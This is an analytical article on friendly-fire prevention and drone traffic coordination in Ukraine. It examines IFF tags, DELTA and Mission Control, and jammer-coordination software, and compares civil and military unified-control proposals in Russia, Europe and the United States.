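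The Russian project may have a slightly different purpose from the Ukrainian one. Yaroslav Honchar, the head of Aerorozvidka, said in Militarnyi's *Russia begins testing IFF system for drones* that Russia's main aim was to coordinate drones with crewed aircraft and avoid accidents between them. Army Recognition's *Russia creates new miniature “friend or foe” system for identifying enemy drones* reports that the transponder works with Parol, Russia's identification system. This lets Russia use interrogators it already has, but a soldier with a rifle or a portable jammer doesn't have one. In April 2026, a year after Rostec's announcement, UNITED24 Media reported that Russian fire groups still struggled to recognise their own drones.

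NATO aircraft use Mark XII, whose newest version, Mode 5, encrypts both the query and the reply. Mark XII can handle 400 queries a second, according to Hulianytskyi and colleagues. Manufacturers have made the equipment small enough for some drones. Shephard Media's *Certified Identify Friend or Foe Capability Expands the Use of Drones*, an article sponsored by the manufacturer Sagetech, describes a "micro" transponder that works with a separate cryptographic computer and can also track up to 400 nearby aircraft by their civil position broadcasts. This equipment is reasonable for a large reconnaissance drone that should return from its missions, but poorly suited to an FPV that is meant to crash behind enemy lines.

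NATO's tracking system for ground forces updates too slowly to be a good substitute. According to Hulianytskyi and colleagues, each vehicle or unit reports its position every five minutes. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 8 kilometres in that time.

### Objections to tags

Honchar, whose organisation promotes drone identification, accepts that IFF "can affect the visibility of a drone". An enemy who detects a tag's reply learns that a drone is there, even if they cannot read it.

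For most radio-controlled drones, though, this adds little to what they already reveal. They transmit video for most of the flight, and both armies can intercept some of these feeds. *Tiny Ukrainian receiver intercepts Russian drone feeds in real time* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a Ukrainian device that does this. *Созданный инженерами РПЦ «Набат» научили смотреть глазами противника* (Boldina, 2026) reports that a Russian detector called Nabat gained the same ability and had reached the troops by October 2026. A tag that replies briefly, and only to queries it can authenticate, would be harder to detect than the video signal.

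Fibre-optic drones, which now make up most of the drones the National Guard uses, are a harder case because a tag's reply would be their only radio signal. The ground station can solve much of this problem by using data from the cable to report the drone's position while the drone stays silent. But direction-finders can't locate a silent drone, so its reported position depends on its own navigation. A drone with no link at all can't report its position this way.

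Captured tags are dangerous because both sides recover and reuse each other's drones. In *Ценный «Чернозем»*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, Volkov and Gorbunov (2026) describe a module that replaces the control unit of a captured FPV within minutes. If a working tag were still on board, the drone could attack Ukrainian positions while identifying itself as Ukrainian. Matiushenko reports in *Що бачить російський дрон. Українська РЕБ-майстерня зчитує коди російських БпЛА* that Ukrainian specialists take Russian drones apart to study their software and frequencies.

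Changing the keys limits the damage from a captured tag. Hulianytskyi and colleagues recommend doing this daily, and note that the Soviet Union once had to replace its entire system after losing control of its secrets. If the keys change at midnight, a tag that Russia captures at noon is useful for at most 12 hours. If each tag also has its own key, the unit that lost the drone can report it and the server can reject that tag at once. But a gun crew working offline from its local cache won't know about the report. Physical protection against tampering was still a planned improvement in September 2025.

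The cost of a tag matters more on cheaper drones. If a tag costs $50, it pays for itself on a $300,000 reconnaissance drone by preventing one loss in 6,000 drones. On a $1,000 interceptor, it has to prevent one in 20. A successful FPV strike also destroys the tag. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukraine can build more than 8 million FPVs a year. Tags for all of them would cost about $400 million.

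Cheaper tags may also be less reliable. Hulianytskyi and colleagues tested two types of programmable radio in a laboratory. A professional model decoded about 99 per cent of the encrypted messages, while a simpler one without precise timing equipment and filters decoded only half. The two ran on different frequencies, so price was not the only difference. A tag that misses half its queries would be a serious problem when a gunner has time for only one. It makes sense to put good tags on expensive, reusable drones first and let cheap ones rely on their ground stations, since that requires software but no extra hardware on the drone.

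The most serious objection is that many of the people who shoot at drones will never query the system. Hulianytskyi and colleagues write that soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles often attacked their own side's aircraft in 2022 because these weapons were not connected to the IFF system. They propose a small device fitted to the launcher, and they want larger missile systems to block a launch automatically when the target gives a valid friendly reply. Neither measure would stop an infantryman with a shotgun or a backpack jammer from attacking a friendly drone.

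Pilots also have a stronger incentive to use the system than jammer and air-defence crews do. UA DroneID makes it easier for pilots to prove their strikes and receive "e-points", according to Cossack Labs. Ukrainian units can exchange these points for equipment, so pilots have a reason to carry a tag even if they don't worry much about friendly fire. The crews get only "less confusion".

Suppose that 40 per cent of drones carry tags but only half of the crews that might engage them check for a tag first. The system then covers a fifth of encounters. Friendly losses fall from 50 to 41, and total losses from 100 to 91. If every crew checked, the same tags would prevent twice as many losses.

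Even a crew that does check learns little when a drone doesn't reply. If 50 friendly and 50 hostile drones are overhead and 40 per cent of the friendly ones carry working tags, 80 drones will not reply, and 30 of those will be friendly. For this reason, some NATO systems classify aircraft as "friend" or "unknown" and do not treat a missing reply as proof of an enemy. If every friendly drone had a tag but jamming blocked one reply in five, 60 drones would not reply, and 10 of those would be friendly. Crews would then have a better reason to shoot at anything that didn't reply, which would increase the danger to any friendly drone whose tag was missing or broken.

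## How close is Ukraine to one system for all its drones, and should there be only one?

A gun crew can use UA DroneID to check that a drone overhead is friendly, but only if the crew asks in time. A traffic system would warn the crew before the drone arrived. Ukraine has built parts of such a system, but none of them manages a flight from planning to landing. They include a shared battlefield map, a planning and reporting tool that all Ukrainian army corps use, and newer programs that assign targets to drone crews or coordinate jammers.

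### DELTA, the shared map

DELTA began in 2016 as a digital map that Aerorozvidka's volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas region. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes how it had grown by late 2024. The Defence Ministry took DELTA over in 2023, and the whole defence sector officially adopted it in August 2024. Soldiers open the map in a browser or on a phone, and their level of command determines what they can see.

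Situational awareness centres in eight cities bring together video from drones and fixed cameras, satellite images and reports from the front. Soldiers add more than 600,000 enemy objects to the map each month. Each entry includes an image and details of its source, so a gunner who doubts it can contact the person who reported it.

*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes DELTA in use at an underground command post. On the live drone video, frames were green around Russian equipment, blue around Ukrainian forces, and orange where the two were hard to tell apart. When a red frame appeared around a running Russian soldier, a duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates. The orange frames suggest that identification can be difficult even at a well-equipped command post with several cameras.

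DELTA shows both sides' forces in near real time, according to CEPA's *The Heart of War*. That is good enough for trenches and most vehicles, but a gunner tracking a drone needs fresher data.

Ukrainian forces use another map besides DELTA, called Kropyva, which first became popular with artillery units. It was also among the three most-used combat systems in a Defence Ministry survey. Kropyva and DELTA exchanged data but were not fully integrated when CSIS examined them. A gunner who looks only at Kropyva could therefore miss a drone flight that its crew had entered in DELTA.

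### What Mission Control plans and what it records

Mission Control, also known as the "synchronization matrix", is the part of DELTA most like air traffic control. According to CSIS, its developers built it to prevent friendly jamming, competition for frequencies and overlapping missions. It looks like a spreadsheet, and drone crews use it to schedule missions by time, target location and type.

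The ministry compared an early version of Mission Control to a calendar for planning employees' work. It showed where drone crews were operating, and its frequency management let drones in one area queue for departure, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian UAV units are actively mastering the Mission Control module*. If two crews want the same channel over the same village, one from 14:00 to 14:20 and the other from 14:10 to 14:30, the second can wait until 14:20 or choose another channel.

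A schedule like this prevents clashes but does not add spectrum. If six channels are usable in an area and each flight occupies one for 20 minutes, the area can take at most 18 radio-controlled flights an hour. The remaining crews have to wait, fly elsewhere or use fibre-optic drones.

In January 2025 the ministry opened Mission Control to all DELTA users. Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews’ Missions* reports that commanders could use it to allocate areas of responsibility, plan crews' routes and coordinate flights with jammer and air-defence units. The ministry said Mission Control reduced the risk of friendly fire, according to dev.ua's *Users of the DELTA combat system have gained access*. Neither article gives a figure for the drones it saved.

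A year later, on 23 January 2026, Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced the launch of Mission Control as if it were new. Crews enter the drone type, launch point, route and task, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Launches “Mission Control” System to Centralize Military Drone Operations*. The emphasis had moved from planning to reporting. Fedorov promised to get rid of the "paper army" and produce monthly ratings and statistics on crews and commanders, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches Mission Control drone system to digitize battlefield* (2026). The artillery was to get a similar tool next.

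*Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*, a progress report by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, similarly describes Mission Control as a tool that "records all unmanned systems operations" and generates dashboards for later analysis. Mission Control replaced two spreadsheet reports that took busy units several hours to fill in and send. All corps and force groupings now use it, and everyone from battalion commanders to the General Staff can see the data.

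The data listed in Mission Control's launch announcements are typed in by crews, not sent live by the drones, although the announcements promised a real-time picture of drone missions. The dashboards appear within minutes after crews enter the data, which is far too slow to keep two drones apart in the air. Mission Control therefore coordinates flights before take-off, if crews enter their plans in advance, and records them afterwards. The ministry does not describe any function that tracks a drone in flight and warns the crews ahead of it when it leaves its route.

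Crews also have a stronger reason to report flights afterward than to enter them in advance. *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that data from Mission Control goes automatically into the ePoints ranking. A crew can still collect its points if it enters a flight only after a successful strike, but a jammer crew along the route needed that information an hour earlier.

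The share of flights the system covers is unclear. In the test phase, 130 units used it to fly 550 missions a day. By January 2025, 300 units were flying 900 a day with it. CSIS gives a much higher figure for about the same time, 106,000 missions a month, or about 3,500 a day. CSIS may have mistaken a running total for a monthly one, since the ministry's running total had passed 100,000 during the test phase.

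By early March 2026, crews had filed more than 150,000 reports, or about 3,700 a day if the count began with the January launch. Molloy's estimate for 2025 is more than 200,000 drones a month, or about 6,700 a day. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one mission can use several drones and one reusable drone can fly many missions. Still, the system probably doesn't include every flight, even though every corps has it.

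### Programs that assign targets and coordinate jammers

Mission Control leaves it to people to act on the plan. Some newer programs go further and send crews or equipment their tasks.

According to *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026), the mobile app Hryfon Zakhid lets one operator assign targets to drone crews from a tablet in real time and without radio, which presumably means without voice calls, since the tablet still needs a data connection. The app appeared in September 2026 and seems to be linked to Operational Command West, one of the Ground Forces' regional commands, so other commands may not use it.

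Giving crews different targets also helps keep their drones apart, because two drones are less likely to arrive over the same vehicle. But it doesn't make the route safe, since both may still fly through jamming from the same friendly jammer on the way.

Ai-Petri comes at the problem from the defenders' side. It started as a jammer from the Ukrainian company Storkway, according to Kotsiuruba's *"Ай-Петрі СВ"* (2026), and its software now coordinates other equipment as well. InternetUA's *"Стратегічне рішення"* (2026) summarises an interview with one of its developers, a special-forces soldier with the call sign Skif. The software works roughly like this:

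1. It collects data from several sources and merges them into one picture of the air.
2. It decides which jammers and other weapons should deal with each target.
3. It coordinates their frequencies so that they do not interfere with each other.
4. When a target is destroyed or a new one appears, it reassigns whatever is free.

Operators and commanders can intervene at any point. The developers want the software to control hundreds of scattered devices, including compatible ones from other manufacturers.

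In October 2026 Ai-Petri's software was running experimentally in Kyiv, Odesa and Zaporizhzhia, and was starting to be introduced in Dnipro. Even in Kyiv it controlled only part of the available equipment, and the rest worked separately. These are large cities under attack from long-range drones, so the experiments provide little evidence of how the software would handle thousands of small Ukrainian drones taking off and landing along the front.

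The claims for Ai-Petri come mostly from people with a stake in it. Petro Poroshenko, a former president who is now an opposition member of parliament, put more than 150 million hryvnias into the project, according to Militarnyi's *Poroshenko Unveils Ai-Petri SV EW to Counter Russian Weapons*. Ai-Petri also has at least one competitor, Pastka, a program that shows detectors and jammers on a map and controls them manually or automatically, according to Militarnyi's *UNWAVE Develops Pastka System for Smart Control of EW Equipment*.

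The closest thing to automatic traffic control in flight is a program for cargo drones. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) says that the operator marks an area on a map and the software calculates routes for a group of drones so that they don't collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator takes over only for the last few minutes. One battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. The program separates the drones in one operator's group, but the ministry does not say that it takes account of other drones, such as a bomber from a neighbouring brigade.

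### What is still missing

The table compares the four main systems on the five functions a wartime traffic system would need. A dash means the published accounts don't describe that function.

| Function | DELTA map and UA DroneID | Mission Control | Hryfon Zakhid | Ai-Petri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing who is flying | Partly: drones that have joined UA DroneID | Partly: flights that crews have entered | Partly: crews that receive targets | Partly: a picture of the air over some cities |
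| Planning routes | – | Yes, before take-off | – | – |
| Reserving corridors | – | Partly: areas, times and frequencies | – | – |
| Telling jammers and guns to hold | Partly: an answer if the crew asks | Partly: plans shared with these units | – | Partly: coordinated frequencies for connected equipment |
| Handling lost links | – | – | – | – |

The largest gap, shown in the last row, is that none of the four systems is known to have pilots enter the route their drone will fly home if its link fails.

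Corridors are only partly in place. Mission Control can show a jammer crew the area and time slot in which a friendly drone is due, but the published accounts mention no order to hold off jamming and no confirmation that the crew has seen the plan.

Ukraine's drone forces also have several commanders. On 6 October 2026 Ukraine's Ground Forces presented their own drone directorate under Colonel Andrii Ostapenko, according to ZAXID.NET's *У Сухопутних військах ЗСУ створили Дронові сили* (2026). The Unmanned Systems Forces are a separate branch, and the National Guard and the intelligence services fly drones too. A single system would need all of them to enter their flights, including secret ones.

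### The case for one controller

Direct agreements between units become unmanageable as the number of units grows. Twenty units in one sector form 190 pairs, any of which may need to agree on routes or frequencies. If the units all report to one centre, they need only 20 connections. The centre can also notice a conflict between two units that don't know about each other, such as a reconnaissance crew and a jammer crew three brigades away.

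Skif is discussing air defence, but his argument is close to a call for air traffic control. He wants to join separate systems in a single control loop because people cannot make the necessary decisions in the few seconds they have. During a mass attack, a command post has to track hundreds of targets and assign them to weapons with limited range and ammunition. Operators start to tire and lose concentration after 15 to 20 minutes, but the attack may last for hours.

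Without coordination, he says, several crews may attack one drone while another gets through untouched. Suppose that ten interceptor crews face ten hostile drones and each crew picks a target at random. The chance that no crew picks a particular drone is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so on average three or four drones face no interceptor. A controller can bring that number down to zero by giving each crew a different target. Real crews do better than chance because they tend to pick the nearest drone, but crews close together will often pick the same one.

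Skif also argues that buying more jammers does not guarantee better protection, because uncoordinated jammers can disrupt Ukraine's own interceptors. In *Одна система для всіх засобів протидії*, an article for Ukraine's Channel 5, Kotsiuruba (2026) likewise argues for a single digital platform that would detect targets, set priorities and assign weapons.

Central control would make it easier to jam selectively, as Anisimov recommends. A controller with an up-to-date list of friendly flights could tell a jammer crew to leave three channels clear until 14:20 and jam the rest. When a Shark and a Zala share a frequency, the controller could also send the Shark around the jammer or delay its flight, which the jammer crew can't do.

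Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister who commanded drone operations on the southern front in 2023, makes a different argument for centralisation. He told Livingstone that some units use drones very efficiently and others don't, and that with Mission Control, commanders "can see the whole picture." They can compare crews, drones and tactics, then spread what works before Russia adapts. This is a good reason to collect everyone's data in one place, but it doesn't show that one headquarters should approve everyone's flights.

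### What a civil simulation found

MATRUS, a 2019 simulation of civil drone traffic, gives some idea of what central management can achieve in good conditions. When drones flew freely, 9.22 per cent of missions came into conflict with another drone under one pattern of routes, and 21.78 per cent under another. Coordination by a central service removed all of these conflicts, but it lengthened flights by 0.95 per cent and reduced the number completed in a given time by about 4.4 per cent.

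This means that for every 1,000 missions, between 92 and 218 fewer would have a conflict, but about 44 fewer missions would be flown in the same period. A 20-minute flight would take 11 seconds longer. If these figures held at the front, the case for central management would be very strong.

The MATRUS figures don't carry over directly to contested airspace, because MATRUS has no jammers, spoofers or gunners. Suppose jamming or spoofing drives 20 per cent of the drones off their planned routes, and the controller doesn't know where they are. Both drones in a pair are then on their planned routes only 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If management prevents conflicts only between such pairs, the other 36 per cent of conflicts return and would affect about 3.3 per cent of missions under the first route pattern and 7.8 per cent under the second.

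Management would also reduce throughput by more than the 4.4 per cent in the simulation. If poor navigation means that each drone needs a block of airspace twice as long and twice as wide, only a quarter as many drones fit at the same height, and the loss could be many times greater.

The simulation counts conflicts between drones, but Ukrainian pilots mostly complain about friendly jammers and guns. A schedule that keeps drones apart helps with these only if the jammer and gun crews receive and follow it.

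### How Ukraine's old central system failed

Ukraine has already seen how slow air defence can be when it depends on central command. In *How Ukraine Hacked Air Defense* (sUAS News, 2026), Stanislav Gryshyn writes that the Soviet-style system the country still had at the start of the full-scale invasion was built for control rather than speed. Radar data went up to a command centre, a colonel considered it, and an order came back down. By then, he writes, the target was "already three towns over".

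In early 2022, Russian jamming and the number of incoming threats overwhelmed this system. Units waited for radio calls that never came. Captains and majors began collecting their own data from radar feeds, civilian flight-tracking apps and volunteers' group chats, because they thought waiting for permission would get them killed.

Gryshyn tells this as a lively story, without response times or loss figures. But the mechanism he describes is believable, because delays at a centre grow much faster than the number of requests. For a single officer who deals with requests one at a time, a standard formula gives the average wait:

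average wait = handling time × load ÷ (1 − load)

The load is the share of the officer's time spent on requests. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer than others.

If each request takes 20 seconds on average, the officer can handle at most 180 an hour. At 120 an hour, the officer is busy two thirds of the time and the average wait is 40 seconds. If requests rise by about 40 per cent, to 170 an hour, the average wait becomes more than eight times as long, at 340 seconds. Above 180 an hour, the queue keeps growing until the attack ends.

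Supporters of central control can fairly reply that software has replaced the colonel. A program that decides in a fraction of a second can handle thousands of requests an hour, and Ai-Petri's developers designed it for mass attacks like those that overwhelmed the old system. This answers the objection about delay, as long as a person does not have to approve each decision, but it does not help if the connection fails.

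DELTA runs on servers in other countries, which protects them from Russian missiles but makes users dependent on the internet. Units at the front mostly connect through Starlink, the American satellite network. A Starlink failure, or local jamming of its terminals, could cut off many units at once.

Live control needs everyone involved to be connected at the same time. Suppose a flight involves the pilot and five jammer or gun crews along the route, each connected 95 per cent of the time. If their connections fail independently, all six are connected only 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). In practice, the failures often won't be independent, because jamming tends to affect neighbouring crews together. Failures are then less frequent but more serious, because a whole stretch of the route loses contact at once.

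A central database would also be very valuable to Russia. Mission Control holds launch points and routes, which could show where drone crews work and when they fly. CSIS notes that nobody deletes data from DELTA, so an intruder could study months of habits as well as that day's plans. Many soldiers used personal or donated phones and tablets. The ministry had a secure environment for these devices that allowed remote wiping, but in late 2024 soldiers did not have to use it. Limits on what each level of command can see reduce the damage from one stolen phone, but not from a stolen administrator's account.

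An intruder who could send orders would be more dangerous than one who could only read them, because a false order to hold all jamming for ten minutes could leave a sector open to attack. Hold orders would therefore need digital signatures, like UA DroneID's replies, and strict limits on the area and time each order could cover.

### Shared plans, local decisions

Units can share one set of plans without giving one controller the power to decide. A pilot's crew enters the route, times and frequencies, and the system sends the relevant part to every jammer and gun crew along the way. These crews keep copies on their own devices, so if the connection fails, they still know that a friendly drone will cross between 14:05 and 14:15 and which channel to leave clear. The hold on jamming and firing ends at 14:15 without a second message.

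Sending plans ahead makes the system much less sensitive to jamming. With the same 95 per cent connection, a message sent three times, several minutes apart, fails to arrive only once in 8,000 cases if the failures are independent. Long outages would raise the true failure rate, but a plan that has half an hour to arrive is still far more likely to get through than an order that must arrive within two seconds.

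The local commander can still override the plan when a hostile drone attacks, which soldiers would do anyway. The system should then alert the pilot that the corridor has closed, if there is a connection. Otherwise, the pilot may lose the drone, so some friendly losses will remain.

How much to centralise should depend on the flight. Central planning makes good sense for a long-range drone, because its crew has time to plan and its route may cross the areas of several brigades, none of which can see the whole route. An FPV crew has only minutes to plan and usually flies within its own brigade's area. It would do better with standing local rules, such as channels that the brigade's jammers always leave clear, and a quick entry in the shared system.

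Cities are the best place for automatic central control because their defenders protect fixed sites and can use cables as well as radio. They also face large waves of hostile drones and have fewer friendly ones overhead than a brigade at the front. The software still needs accurate information on interceptors and any friendly aircraft, and the experiments in Kyiv and Odesa could show whether it gets that information. The most useful result would be counts of friendly losses and missed targets in districts with and without the software.

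Ukraine's current arrangement is closer to shared data than to a single controller. DELTA gives units a common map, but they make most decisions themselves. Users can set alerts for a particular zone through DELTA's messaging service, although CSIS found that the service was still hard to use and scale up. The weak points are flights that nobody enters in the system, crews that don't check the map, and programs that can't exchange data.

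Ai-Petri's developers propose that the state set common compatibility requirements for the equipment it buys. This would probably help more than choosing one program for everyone. An artillery unit could keep using Kropyva and a jammer crew could keep using Pastka, as long as both received the same flight plans and hold orders. The ministry would have to own the standard, because a company that controlled it could make its competitors' jammers harder to connect.

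## Who proposes unified drone control outside Ukraine?

Outside Ukraine, anyone who wants to coordinate drones usually has to do it with airliners in the same sky. Like a Ukrainian gun crew, they have to distinguish the aircraft that have permission to fly from the few that are hostile. Different organisations hold the information needed. Civil controllers have flight plans and transponder signals, but their radars often miss small, low drones. Armies and border forces may have sensors that find such drones, but they don't always know which ones have permission.

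### When most users obey the rules

In peacetime, a drone that doesn't identify itself is probably harmless. Suppose a region has 10,000 drone flights a month, of which 5 are hostile, and 2 per cent of the lawful drones fail to broadcast their identity because of a fault or a careless owner. The silent drones then include about 200 harmless ones and at most 5 hostile ones. A crew that shot at every silent drone would shoot at about 40 harmless drones for each hostile one. In the earlier example from the front, 50 of the 80 drones that didn't reply were hostile.

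Mistakes are also more dangerous in airspace open to civil flights, because a crew that fires near an airport could hit a passenger jet rather than just a friendly quadcopter. Jamming could also disrupt the satellite navigation that airliners use. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, so it developed its methods without having to account for these risks.

Flight plans work well when nearly everyone files them. The main proposals differ in who would run the system and how far each has progressed.

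| Proposal | Who would control it | Data shared between civil and military users | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almaz-Antey's drone monitoring system, Russia | The state air traffic system | Flight plans and tracks from civil and military sensors | Proposal, with some parts in development |
| Zelenskyy's joint air shield, Europe | Not specified | Not specified | Idea |
| "Drone wall", European Union | Member states, with EU coordination | Sensor data on hostile drones | Planned |
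| UTM, United States | Private suppliers under FAA oversight | Flight data that authorities can request | Early services; main rule under review |
| National drone framework, United States | A national system with no named operator | A common picture for agencies and companies | Idea |
| Lattice counter-drone software, United States | A Pentagon task force | Sensor data from military and federal agencies | Contract awarded |

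### Drones that Russian controllers cannot see

Dmitry Savitsky is a deputy head of Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the S-400 air-defence missile system. In May 2026 he proposed adding drone monitoring to Russia's unified air traffic management system, according to www1.ru. He argued that small and medium drones often fly where civil controllers can't see them. Under his proposal, the state would use civil and military sensors to track each drone from the filing of its flight plan to its landing. Equipment in the main and regional air traffic centres would exchange data with air-defence units, government departments and the police.

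Almaz-Antey calls the principle a "single pot", in which one centre collects flight plans and data from every sensor. The Russian site Carexpo, summarising an interview with Savitsky, reported that 12 landing sites had some of the equipment by June 2026. The equipment includes receivers that locate an aircraft by comparing when its signal reaches several points, so they can't locate a drone that isn't transmitting.

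StateWatch's *Sanctioned Almaz-Antey to create a single digital platform for drone flight control* (2025) describes a related project already under way that year, a platform on which users would see drones, calculate routes and receive notices about their flights. The first stage was to connect the state airspace corporation's head office in Moscow with its branches in Khabarovsk and Krasnoyarsk. StateWatch is a Ukrainian organisation that tracks Russian arms makers, and its account covers Almaz-Antey's plans, not a working system.

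The danger to airliners is real, though Savitsky's company has an obvious interest in a system it would build itself. In December 2024, fragments of a Russian air-defence missile hit an Azerbaijan Airlines jet near Grozny while Russian forces were responding to Ukrainian drones. The jet crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In April 2026 the Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries announced that they had settled the matter, including compensation, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL*.

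Civil controllers already know where an airliner is, so giving their data to missile crews is a sensible aim. Sending military data to civil controllers is harder, because a map of everything that military radars detect also shows where they detect nothing, which would help anyone planning a drone attack. Civil controllers could instead receive only the tracks and closures that affect their own traffic. Almaz-Antey accepts that the problems of incompatible data formats and protecting the data links are still unsolved.

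### Hostile drones that cross European borders

The European proposals mostly cover air defence and barely address traffic control. At the Warsaw Security Forum in autumn 2025, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy proposed a joint shield against Russian aerial threats. Euromaidan Press' *Zelenskyy proposes drone-killer network to stop attacks over Europe* describes it as a regional network of air-defence systems, mobile fire groups, jammers and interceptor drones. The article does not specify who would command the network or how it would identify civil aircraft.

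The case for copying Ukraine rests on its experience. Ukraine reported shooting down 568 of 595 drones (about 95 per cent) and 43 of 48 missiles in one attack on 28 September 2025. These are Ukraine's own figures, and there were no airliners overhead. Much of the time, a European network would instead face one or two drones crossing a border at night, which are harder to pick out from ordinary traffic than a raid of 595. A country at peace also has less reason to accept the risks of shooting.

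The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for a "drone wall" in September 2025, after Russian drones entered Poland. The Commission later renamed it the European Drone Defence Initiative. It would link sensors, jammers and interceptors across member states. In October 2025, the Commission planned to have a first capability by the end of 2026 and a complete one by the end of 2027. Member states would keep control of their own forces, so the plan depends on, for example, a Lithuanian interceptor crew being able to use data from a Polish radar.

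The European Defence Agency (EDA), which helps EU countries develop and buy military equipment, is surveying companies to find out what they can offer. The EDA (2026) issued the survey in May as part of its UASresolve consultation. The survey is not a tender. The agency will pass the answers to its member states, which can then decide whether to buy anything, separately or together.

The questions indicate what a joint system would need. Companies must state whether their equipment can recognise friendly aircraft, report a confidence level for a track and pass that track to another unit. They must also list the data formats it supports. These include ASTERIX, which European civil air traffic systems use for radar data, and Link 16, a NATO military data link. Equipment that handles both could help move data between civil and military centres, though governments would still have to agree on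 who may see it.

The EDA also asks companies how much the operator decides, with options ranging from confirming each action to "fully autonomous decision and execution". Companies can also answer that their system needs no operators. The EDA is only asking what exists, so the survey doesn't show that any government wants to buy such systems.

Frequentis, an Austrian maker of air traffic control equipment, already advertises such a product for armed forces. Its brochure, *Uncrewed Air Operation Suite (UAOS)*, describes software that shows crewed aircraft, friendly drones and possible targets in a single picture. The software takes friendly positions from transponders or the drones' ground stations, then compares them with data from radars, cameras and microphones. It can also authorise flights and plan routes for interceptors.

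This is closer to real air traffic control than Zelenskyy's shield is, because friendly and hostile flights appear in the same system. However, the brochure is an advertisement. It cites nationwide systems in several European countries and Australia as references, but it names no army that uses the combined product and gives no results under jamming.

### Too many lawful drones for human controllers

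The US civil programme, UTM, is instead meant to let large numbers of lawful drones fly without a human controller for each one. A 2024 law required the FAA to set up procedures for approving private UTM suppliers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025). A proposed rule called Part 146 would put these suppliers under FAA oversight. A drone operator could hire a supplier or do the job itself, according to the US law firm Crowell & Moring.

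Part 108, the companion rule for the drones, would open up much more airspace. According to CSIS, it would allow flights near airports, over people and within 50 feet of buildings. The 2024 law gave the FAA four months to publish a proposal, but the agency took until August 2025, almost a year past the deadline. It then had until 7 December 2026 to issue a final rule. Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the final text went to the White House's regulatory office in July, but its substance was not yet public. It may differ from the proposal.

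The most disputed part of the proposal would, Ryan reports, require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones under some conditions. The rule wouldn't apply to aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The argument for the rule is that a drone can easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position. It needs its own sensors to find one that doesn't, and these add weight and cost.

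A pilot may not see a small drone in time to yield. A light aircraft at 120 knots covers about 62 metres a second, so a pilot who first notices a drone at 300 metres has less than five seconds to recognise it and turn. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on position broadcasting and right of way. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

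According to AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026), the FAA announced a second phase of its BEYOND programme in August 2026. The programme tests drone flights beyond the operator's sight, and the second phase will have up to eight new participants.

### Calls for one national controller

Tom Walker, the chief executive of the US drone company DroneUp, thinks UTM's approach is too loose. In *America Is Flying Blind*, Walker (2025) proposes a national framework that would "actively control and manage drone traffic" and connect the armed forces, police, emergency services and companies. He argues that disaster response suffers because agencies' drones can't communicate with each other, and that the armed forces, intelligence services and police work from different pictures of the sky.

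DroneUp sells software for connecting drone systems, so it could profit from such a framework. Walker gives no figures for delayed rescues or collisions. His complaint about separate pictures is plausible, but like Myronenko's case for Mission Control, it supports sharing data more than central control.

Patrick McKay, a reader who commented below the article, argues instead that the government should deregulate drones outside crowded airspace, because serious collisions with crewed aircraft are very unlikely there. He may be right while there are few drones. But if flights are spread at random, the number of possible conflicts grows roughly with the square of the number of drones, so ten times as many drones would produce about a hundred times as many conflicts. Neither Walker nor McKay says at what density the rules should change.

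### Counter-drone crews with separate screens

The US armed forces' more immediate problem is that different agencies' counter-drone systems don't share data well. "We need a common air picture that includes drones," Brigadier General Matt Ross told police officers in December 2025, MeriTalk reports. Ross directs Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon body that coordinates counter-drone work. He wants to combine classified and unclassified sensors and share the result across jurisdictions.

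In March 2026 the task force chose Lattice, software from the American arms company Anduril, as the common system. It is supposed to let soldiers and federal agents share sensor data and coordinate their response, according to the task force's public affairs officer, Scher (2026), in *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*. The purchasing agreement covers up to $20 billion, but the first counter-drone order was worth $87 million, according to COTS Journal's *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*.

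Both announcements cover finding and stopping hostile drones, but neither explains how an agency would register its own flights so that another agency's crew would not target them. For its own aircraft, the US military has long relied on the same altitude limits and daily orders as other armies, which work only for reported flights.

### Two laser firings in Texas

In February 2026 US personnel twice fired a counter-drone laser at the wrong object near the Mexican border. The first time, near El Paso, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used a laser on loan from the Pentagon. The crew believed the target was a Mexican cartel's drone, but it was apparently a party balloon, according to Michigan Public (2026). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that CBP shot down Mylar balloons, while OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border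 Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the laser hit nothing.

Late on 10 February the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, then lifted it within hours. The Trump administration blamed a cartel drone, but an official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the FAA acted because drones from a base near the airport were flying outside normal paths and it couldn't predict where they would be. A regulator that doesn't know where the drones are, or where a laser may fire, has little choice but to close a large area.

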